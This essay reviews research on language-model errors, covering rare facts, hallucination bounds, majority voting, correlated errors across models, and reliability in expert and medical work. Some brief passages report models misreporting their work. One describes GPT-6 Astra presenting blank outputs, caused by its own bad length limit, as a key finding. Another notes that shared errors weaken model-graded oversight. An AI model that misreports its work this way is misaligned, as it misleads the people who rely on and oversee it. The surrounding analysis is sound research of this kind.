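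A rise in accuracy with the number of documents is better evidence that repetition helps a network memorise a fact than that the jury theorem is at work. The count includes only documents that mention the right answer, so it does not measure how a majority of right sources outvotes a minority of wrong ones. The count is also rough. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents and found that about 60% contained something relevant to the question.

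Kandpal and colleagues were pessimistic about scale. Extending their trend line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They also didn't expect adding more text to help much, because five separate collections covered much the same facts and had much the same gaps.

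Later tests confirmed that a fact's frequency affects recall, but they did not show that models cannot learn rare facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo, an open research model, recalls it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates wrong answers where the model never stored the fact from those where it stored the fact but failed to recall it.

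A fact counted as stored if a model could supply it after reading a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact, and as recalled if the model could answer a question about it without the passage. A model might know from context that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out their reasoning.

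Rarity mostly affected recall. Frontier models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. When allowed to reason first, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues also found that making a model bigger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve its recall.

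The definitions somewhat widen the gap between stored and known facts. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model answered all four versions of a question, including two that asked it in reverse. All the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training. A fact that appears only in a local archive or a specialist journal may well not be stored at all.

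### Facts that appear only once

Language models would still sometimes hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods as fact, even if every sentence in their training text were true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why this happens with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. When they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three tries.

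Suppose a collection contains ten statements of birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two local people. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that its subject appears in none of the other nine. By the same logic, about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people who aren't in the collection. A model that imitates the source will state birthdays for such people just as often, with a 1 in 365 chance of guessing each one correctly.

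The share of facts that appear once is therefore an estimate of how much is missing. The model may remember the two local people, but their presence indicates that many others like them are missing from the collection.

Let *s* be the share of training statements about subjects that appear only once, *N* the number of statements, and *W* the number of possible wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

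error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated. A calibrated model is right on about 70% of the statements it gives a 70% chance of being true. With 100 million birthday statements, 364 wrong dates per person and *s* at 20%, the bound for a calibrated model is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can get down to about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact here.

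The formula does not include the size of the model. A larger network can't average away errors about people it has never read about, although a larger collection of text may cover more of those people. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by Kalai and Vempala, did not allow for a model answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that earlier bound becomes vacuous when the collection is very large compared with the number of possible statements missing from it.

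Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. In very simple models that predict each item from the one before, the share of false statements about films rose from almost 0% to about 50% as the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%. This increase is in the direction the theory predicts, but only half as steep as the bound would suggest for a calibrated model. Small transformers trained on invented biographies showed the same tendency.

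Miao and Kearns also reduced the falsehoods by making a model overconfident about part of its training data. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times towards the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40% in one small transformer. The model had become more likely to write about the people it knew well, without learning more facts about others. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%.

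### Scoring that rewards a guess

The bound applies to a model that has only been trained to imitate text. Later training could train it to output "I don't know" when it has no basis for an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for that response, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than not answering. The tenth gave partial credit.

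They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its probability *p* of being right is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 10% chance on another 40:

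| | Answers everything | Answers only if at least 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 61 | 57 |
| Wrong | 39 | 3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Ordinary score | 61 | 57 |
| Score with 9 points off per error | −290 | 30 |

The cautious model makes 36 fewer errors but ranks second on an ordinary leaderboard. Its advantage depends on identifying which questions it is uncertain about, which is easier when the fact is missing from its training data than when most of its sources make the same false claim.

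### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

Rarity also matters when the prompt contains everything a model needs. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (*Embers of autoregression*, 2024) asked models to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The same procedure decodes every message, but GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the original was a likely sentence and only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

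Accuracy also depended on the size of the shift. Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and shifts of 1 and 3 are also common. GPT-4 was right at least half the time on these three shifts and less than 3% of the time on every other shift. Claude 3 could handle some of the rare shifts, but it was also most accurate at 13.

McCoy and colleagues explain the preference for likely answers with Bayes' rule:

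P(message | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | message) × P(message)

Only one message fits the cipher exactly, so the second factor shouldn't affect the answer. But if the model decodes imprecisely, several messages remain possible. If the letters make "chanted" 5 times as likely as "changed", but "changed" is 20 times as likely in that sentence, then "changed" will be 4 times as likely overall. GPT-4 replaced "chanted" with "changed" in a message about names that people had chanted for security reasons.

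Preferring the likely word is usually a good way to correct a slip, but here it pushes every attempt towards the same wrong word. Taking the most common of several attempts would therefore make the error more certain.

McCoy and colleagues claim that unlikely cases are harder for these models, not that they are impossible. Their main tests used plain prompts without a chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, but the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time.

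The gap returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with *i*, the model was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. The 51% and 92% figures come from models that are now old, so they are a poor guide to how well current models handle ciphers. McCoy and colleagues suggest running code as a possible remedy, since a program's accuracy does not depend on how likely its output is.

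### What helps depends on what the sources got wrong

For a question of fact, we can now separate three situations by looking at the texts behind the answer. The figures are invented:

| | Texts with the right answer | Texts with the leading wrong answer | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many sources, independent mistakes | 40 of 100 | 5 | Right |
| Many sources, one misconception | 40 of 100 | 60 | Wrong |
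| Few sources | 1 of 1 | 0 | Right, if the model can recall it |

When many sources make independent mistakes, a low sampling temperature removes most of the error, and a larger model helps further. Kandpal and colleagues found that on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. Frontier models now store nearly all the facts in tests like the one by Calderon and colleagues, so their remaining errors are mostly failures of recall. Search can still help with recall, but there is little reason for a model to abstain.

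A shared misconception is the hardest of the three to fix. Adding parameters doesn't correct it, since a lower loss only means a closer fit to the text. A confidence threshold won't filter it out either, because the model is confident in it. Kalai and colleagues note that later training does reduce some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, presumably because people or other checks supply a correction that most texts did not. Search helps only if it finds a better source.

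Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, measured something close to this with 1,094 questions on which web sources disagree. Most sources might date Mother Teresa's birth to 26 August 1910, for instance, while some say 27 August. They tested 32 models without search. The best, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of questions and only one on 45.3%. The results for one family of models show what size changed:

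| | Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gave both accounts | 1.7% | 32.3% |
| Gave one account | 17.0% | 59.2% |
| Gave neither, or added a wrong one | 81.4% | 8.5% |

The larger model failed much less often, but on most questions it still gave one account as if there were no other. Pan and colleagues found that the account supported by more documents tends to dominate, and that models recall both accounts more often when more documents support the less common one. Size is not the only influence, since Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters gave both accounts about half as often as Qwen3.5 of the same size. These questions test whether a model can recall a disagreement between reputable sources, not whether it repeats a myth. A user who receives one confident date could not tell from the answer that sources disagree.

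Search helps most on questions that few training documents cover. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three paragraphs from a keyword search of Wikipedia, accuracy rose for all questions, and most for rare ones. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that searches the model's own training text. One AI agent retrieves documents, a second checks that they are relevant, and a third answers. Accuracy improved substantially on questions with few relevant documents, and searching the training text worked better than searching outside sources.

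That last result makes sense if the trouble is recall, as Calderon and colleagues found. The model had already been trained on those documents, but it can use a passage more easily when it is in the prompt than when it is stored in the parameters. But searches also miss rare subjects more often than common ones. If the search finds nothing and the model can't reliably recall the fact, a larger model will produce a more plausible birthday that is no more likely to be right, and it should answer that it doesn't know.

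## Asking many times and asking many models

Someone who doubts a model's answer can put the same question to that model again or to a different one. Researchers can count the answers as votes, which lets them test directly whether errors cancel.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang and colleagues had a model answer each question many times, writing out its reasoning each time, and kept the most common final answer. This majority vote improved the results of all four models they tested on every task. It works when valid solutions end in the same answer but mistakes lead to many different ones.

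In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) counted how many problems a model solves at least once in repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, where models fix real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. Software can check every attempt by running the project's tests, so one good fix among 250 is enough.

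### At least one right, or the most common one right

The two counts can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 70%:

| Samples | At least one is right | The most common one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 11 | 98% | 8% |
| 101 | almost 100% | under 0.01% |

If each of *n* samples is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which always rises with *n*. Voting improves with more samples only if the right answer is the model's most common one.

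Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured both quantities in published records of maths tests. The records hold 256 samples per problem for the smallest model and 10,000 for the other two:

| Model and test | One sample | Most common answer | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, competition maths | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, school maths | 77% | 87% | 100% |
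| Llama-3-70B, school maths | 93% | 97% | 100% |

Voting helped all three models. On competition maths, though, the gains had nearly stopped by 64 samples. On 43% of those problems, the smallest model produced the right answer at least once but gave some other answer more often. (A few of the right answers may have been lucky guesses.)

That model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's correct answers therefore came from problems where most samples were wrong but disagreed with one another.

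Bay and Yearick also compared five separate sessions with the same model and found that its success rate on a given problem hardly changed. Repeated samples behave like independent voters on any one problem. The vote stops improving because every voter is equally prone to the same wrong answer. The larger Llama model did better on school maths because the right answer was its most common one on more problems, and taking more votes from the smaller model could not achieve that. These are small, old models, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current ones.

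### Five ways of counting the votes

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voting helps when no program can check the answer. The researchers used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and 335 questions with two possible answers. A hundred were factual, a hundred asked whether an everyday scenario makes sense, and a hundred concerned events after the models' training. The other 35 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Each model answered every question 25 times, so pooling all five gave 125 votes per question.

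They counted the votes in five ways, including an ordinary majority. Two others used the models' stated confidence, either by taking the most confident answer or by giving confident votes more weight. Another gave more weight to answers that the models expected to be popular.

The last rule picks the answer that is more popular than the voters predicted. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know it is Harrisburg, but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is then 92%, but its actual share is 80%, so the rule picks Harrisburg. This works only if some voters know the truth and know that most people don't.

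None of the rules consistently beat a single answer. The results for two of the models show how uneven the effect of a simple majority was:

| Questions | Qwen3-235B, one answer | Qwen3-235B, majority of 25 | GPT-oss-20B, one answer | GPT-oss-20B, majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 69.9% | 69.9% | 74.0% | 79.9% |
| Everyday scenarios | 75.6% | 77.1% | 62.5% | 38.9% |
| Later events | 51.8% | 52.1% | 50.1% | 49.3% |
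| Expert exam | 21.4% | 20.2% | 10.1% | 11.7% |

The four tests are not equally informative. The models did no better than coin flips on later events, so their samples may have held no information for a vote to extract. They did far worse than coin flips on the expert exam, but its makers had rejected questions that leading models could answer, which selected for errors that models share. The exam result confirms that shared errors exist but doesn't show how common they are.

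GPT-oss-20B's drop in accuracy under majority voting on everyday scenarios is hard to explain. A majority vote can be that much less accurate than single answers only if many of the wrong majorities are narrow, around 60 to 40, and narrow majorities should often flip when the model is sampled again. Yet when the researchers changed the sampling temperature and drew 25 new answers, the majority changed in only 1.5% of cases on this test. Part of the drop may therefore come from how their software read or counted the answers. Two other models show similar drops.

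With 100 questions per test, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the study could have missed a gain of a few points. The study is good evidence that voting can't reliably replace checking, but it doesn't show that voting never helps.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also studied maths problems, with 200 samples for each. When several models erred on the same question from MATH, a set of competition problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time, far more than chance would produce given how many wrong answers are possible. The researchers attribute the success of sampling in maths to verifiers that filter out wrong answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because self-consistency raises maths scores without a verifier.

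To test whether shared knowledge causes models to agree, researchers showed them 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was right, but some pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The scale accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so a common preference for B would not explain the agreement. Both models might tend to pick C when the string contains a C. The experiment shows that models share habits as well as facts, but it does not show how much those habits contribute to errors on real questions.

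The study used two-option questions, which limits how far its results generalise. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call this the most favourable setting for voting, but in one respect it is the least favourable, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer. In Bay and Yearick's maths records, the scattering of wrong answers accounted for more than half of the vote's successes. The study also tested only open models, so we can't tell from it how the strongest commercial ones would do.

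### Whether better models make the same mistakes

A panel of different models should do better than repeated samples from one model if the models err in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

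Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The measure therefore counts only the agreement above chance:

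similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option. Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar ability from different developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

If scale removes independent errors and leaves shared ones, the mistakes of better models should grow more alike, as they do here. But faulty answer keys would have a similar effect, because accurate models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Question difficulty might also matter, although Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

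Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a working paper that lists a bot as co-author, argues that question difficulty explains most of the agreement between models. The median similarity between models was 0.498, but the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. However, this kind of adjustment estimates difficulty from the models' own results. If most models get a question wrong because of a common misconception, the question counts as difficult and the adjustment removes the shared error, even though a panel of those models would still get the question wrong.

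Measured correlations between voters vary by task, but several are high enough that large panels add little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between forecasting agents that run the same model, and 0.40 between agents from different model families. It uses the formula for the effective number of voters to calculate that ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents from different families about 2.2. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a panel of three models was about one percentage point more accurate than a single model, whereas independent errors would have produced a gain of about nine points. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.25, between two models that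 judged the same claims.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. A judge that would make the same mistake will mark it as correct. In Goel and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B to be right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, for which the researchers had the correct answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

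### Competition and shared failures

Choosing among several models' answers can't help when every answer is wrong. Suppose five models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only one question in 100,000. But if all five are wrong on 6% of questions, even a perfect way of choosing leaves an error rate of 6%. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) calls this limit the co-failure ceiling and examines it in 67 frontier models.

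Roth (2026), in *The AI Efficient Market Hypothesis*, gives an economic argument for expecting such overlap. Suppose three cheap models are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and together they cost as much as one expensive model that is right 92% of the time. A majority of the cheap models would be right 97% of the time, so buyers could get better answers for the same money. In finance, the efficient market hypothesis holds that easy bargains like this don't last. Roth assumes that the same is true of AI models and works out what they must then be like:

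- If voting offers no bargain, the models' mistakes must fall mostly on a small set of questions that all of them find hard.
- If sending each question to the most suitable model offers no bargain, no specialist can be much better on a common and easily recognised kind of question.
- If picking answers with a reliable verifier offers no bargain, the models must fail on nearly the same questions.

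Commercial models' results on the MMLU exam questions fit these predictions. In quarterly snapshots, combining models helped little, and their errors overlapped heavily. But leading models now answer most MMLU questions correctly, which leaves little room for combining them to help, and mistakes in the answer key would make the remaining errors look shared.

The argument doesn't depend on shared training data or architecture. It shows what must be true of the models if there are no bargains, but not how they came to be that way. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) suggests one way this could happen. In its mathematical model, developers with the same production methods compete for leaderboard rank and can settle on identical mixes of abilities, because none would gain by changing its mix alone.

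When models make the same mistakes, the consequences could extend beyond wrong answers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which misleading information pushed the price five to seven times further from its true value when language models took part than when only random traders did. This happened because the models erred together, and using models from more providers did not address the main cause. The simulation had only one asset, so it shows how such a failure could happen but not how likely it is in a real market.

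### Eight attempts and a test suite

The results are much better when software can check the answers. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, compared a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The small model wrote eight programs for each task. Software ran the programs on a set of visible tests and, from the programs that passed, chose the one the model had given the highest average probability per token. The researchers then graded the chosen program on tests not used in the selection.

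| Coding test | 7 billion parameters, eight checked attempts | 32 billion parameters, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The small model roughly matched the large one on MBPP+ and beat it on the other three benchmarks, though only narrowly on LiveCodeBench. It used about a quarter of the memory and was faster on all four, because a graphics chip can generate eight attempts at once in little more time than one takes.

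This result supports sampling but not voting. The selection doesn't depend on how many attempts agree, so it can pick one correct program over seven that share the same mistake.

Galanti and colleagues also tried the method without ready-made tests, so the model had to write its own. Software chose a program partly by grouping programs that passed the same tests, so the choice again depended partly on voting. A compressed version of the small model solved 46.3% of BigCodeBench tasks with one attempt. With 50 attempts, it solved 53.5% using its own tests and 67.9% using the supplied ones. Many of its own tests gave the same result for right and wrong programs.

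Galanti and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model, which stores each parameter in 16 bits, with a compressed version that uses only one bit. The compressed model was 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate with one attempt. However, the share of tasks it solved at least once in 50 attempts changed by no more than 1.5 points, and two to four attempts with checked answers were enough to match the original's single-attempt score. The compression had mostly added random errors rather than removing the model's ability to solve the tasks.

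Making a model smaller can do damage that is harder to repair with more attempts. On LiveCodeBench, with eight attempts each, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters solved 19.8%, 27.5% and 33.9% of the tasks. Even after 500 attempts, 57% of the tasks had no correct program for a verifier to find. On such tasks, a larger model may write solutions that a smaller one almost never produces.

### Errors that vary and errors that stay

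Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error changes from run to run. They asked each question at least 30 times in most experiments, and split the error into a constant part (the square of the bias) and a varying part (the variance). For answers scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, with a probability *p* of being right, the average squared error is

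(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the constant part of the error, and the second is the part that varies between runs. If a model is right on 90% of runs, the terms are 0.01 and 0.09, so most of the error varies. If it is right on only 10%, they are 0.81 and 0.09, so most of the error is constant. The researchers used related formulas for probabilities and for code that passes some tests and fails others.

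Averaging the probabilities from groups of up to 32 runs of OpenAI's o4-mini on hard science questions shrank the varying part of the error in inverse proportion to the number of runs, but didn't change the constant part. Both results follow from the variance formula for independent voters.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors varied more when models wrote longer reasoning or took more actions, and this held for every model they tested. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, but difficulty isn't the only cause. When the researchers divided the runs on each question into longer and shorter ones, the longer runs varied more even though accuracy was similar. Telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced the share of error that varied between runs for most models. Longer reasoning on a given run may therefore be a sign that the model is having trouble rather than the cause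 of the trouble.

In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the varying share of the error fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend there was noisy. Total error fell with size at every level of difficulty, so on the hardest questions larger models reduced their constant errors at least as fast as their varying ones. This is evidence against the idea that scale mostly removes random errors.

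It is compatible with both averaging among layers and the evidence that better models make more similar mistakes. A layer makes the same error each time it processes the same text, so that error belongs to the constant part, and better averaging inside the network could reduce it. A larger model can also make fewer constant errors while sharing a larger proportion of the remaining ones with other models.

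The models in this study date from 2025, so the proportions may have changed.

### What asking again can reveal

If a model gives different answers to the same factual question, at most one of them is right. Asking the question several times is an easy way to find such unstable answers. When a model gives its usual answer 70% of the time, five runs will all agree only about 17% of the time, so a handful of runs will usually reveal that much instability.

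If all five runs agree, the answer is probably not a random slip, but it may still be a popular myth. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones either. They suggest using expected agreement as a warning sign. When a model predicts a consensus on a risky question, the system could search for documents, run a tool or refer the question to a person.

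A second model adds information, but less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. If instead they are both wrong on 12% of questions, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, the rate Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard, an answer they agree on is right 91% of the time.

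Repetition is also harder to use when a model acts instead of answering because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, actions often can't be undone. For example, an agent that has deleted the wrong files can't go back and average 32 attempts.

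## Reliability in medicine, law and expert work

Someone who asks a model about chest pain or a clause in a lease needs that one answer to be right. If models' mistakes are independent noise, using a larger model or asking the question several times should make the answer reliable. If models have learned the same mistakes from the same text, an answer can be confidently worded and repeatable but still wrong. If a model reasons, it should also handle cases unlike those it was trained on, as long as it has the facts.

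Each expectation may hold for some questions and fail for others. Tests in realistic settings give some idea of how often each holds. Unlike maths puzzles, they also involve a person who has to describe the problem and then decide what to believe.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that people usually answer in about a minute. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, word order or details of a picture but require the same skill. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

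Each family has four questions, and the model answers each question six times. The strictest score is the chance that four answers picked at random for each question, 16 in all, are all right. If the model gets *c* of its six answers to a question right, the chance for that question is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4). A single wrong answer lowers this from 100% to 5/15, or 33%. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions.

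The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged only 86% on the strict score. Four of the 18 models show the range:

| | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
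| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only 70% of the time. It does better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. For the same reason, even four tries with a perfect checker to pick out a right answer would raise its score by only a tenth of a point.

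The weaker models' errors vary more from try to try, but less than independent errors would. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is wrong on 31.3% of single tries, so if its errors were independent, it would be wrong four times in a row about 1% of the time. The actual figure is 16.4%. For all 18 models, the chance of four wrong answers in a row is more than half the chance of one.

Errors that persist through four tries fall from 16.4% in the weakest model to 2.1% in the strongest, and other errors fall from 14.9% to 0.1%. Better models therefore make fewer errors of both kinds, as Hägele and colleagues found on hard questions, although these models differ in age and training as well as size. Almost all the errors that remain in the strongest model are ones that repetition can't remove.

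Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of four questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. That question produced 78 wrong answers, while the other three produced 11 combined. A mistake in the answer key would cause the same pattern, but that family had passed a manual check for ambiguity.

When one of the twelve best models failed any question in a family of four variants, it usually failed only one and got the other three right every time. This was true of 61% to 85% of such families, depending on the model. These models therefore rarely lacked the ability altogether, but a user who tries one on three similar cases learns little about the fourth. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score was 80.5%, close to the 77.4% expected if failures within a family were unrelated.

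Letting a model reason for longer helped far more on maths and rule-following questions than on vision questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort on the former, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on the latter. A model can catch a slip in a procedure by writing out its steps, but this doesn't help much if it has misread the picture. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so the exam somewhat understates how reliable models are on text-only work.

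It is also pessimistic because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Mollick (2026), who used Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its weak spots are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. On the exam, the same model failed 6.6% of single tries at simple questions. Both reports can be right if such failures are now too rare for one person to notice much in ordinary use.

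### Work that an employer would accept

Expert work usually has many parts, and one bad part can spoil the rest. Epoch AI tests models on jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results against what it expects of an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

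In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports November results for six newer models on the test. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A pilot experiment from the October round shows how a 65% score can still mean failure. GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone could catch this error only by looking at the blank outputs or knowing what limit would be sensible, because the report's conclusions follow from the faulty data.

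No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch maintains its list. Epoch removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. Some failures are also a matter of taste. Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a graphic where Epoch's designer drew a simple chart, and another employer might have minded less.

More generally, a model's approval of its own draft is weak evidence of quality, because models in the November round preferred their own output to better human work.

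In another test, AA-Briefcase, models work from thousands of emails, messages and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the top model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Anthropic has since replaced that model. A model can score this low even if it meets most criteria. If a task had 20 criteria and a model met each one 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 on about 3% of attempts.

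Repeated attempts help with some of this work. Briefly's *AI agents failed at real-world consulting tasks* describes an early-2026 test by the company Mercor that covered consulting, banking and legal tasks. AI agents completed less than 25% of the tasks on the first try and 40% when they had eight tries. The extra tries therefore helped with at least 15% of the tasks, provided someone could recognise the successful attempt. On the other 60%, all eight attempts failed. Newer models have since replaced those agents, so the gap between one try and eight is more informative than either score.

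### An exam without the familiar answer

Medical exams are a poor test of whether a model can handle an unfamiliar patient, because a model may recognise the right answer without working it out. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate recognition from reasoning. They replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test. A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of the questions, and six models answered both versions of those.

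| | Original questions | Familiar answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on the two versions, because both require the same clinical reasoning.

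That argument is too strong. A student can answer the original question by spotting one good option, but has to rule out every remaining option to choose "none". The altered question is therefore harder for anyone. No doctors took it, so we don't know how many points they would have lost. Exam writers may also rarely make "none" the right answer, so avoiding it would usually be a good habit.

Even so, some models lost four times as much as others. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, which suggests that training to reason helped them rely less on familiar answers. With only 68 questions, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from about 3 to 19 points. Developers have replaced all six models, so the scores themselves are out of date.

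Real patients pose a further difficulty because the model has no list of options to choose from. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) contrasts models' high scores on medical exams with their much less impressive recommendations in a large study of real emergency-room visits.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

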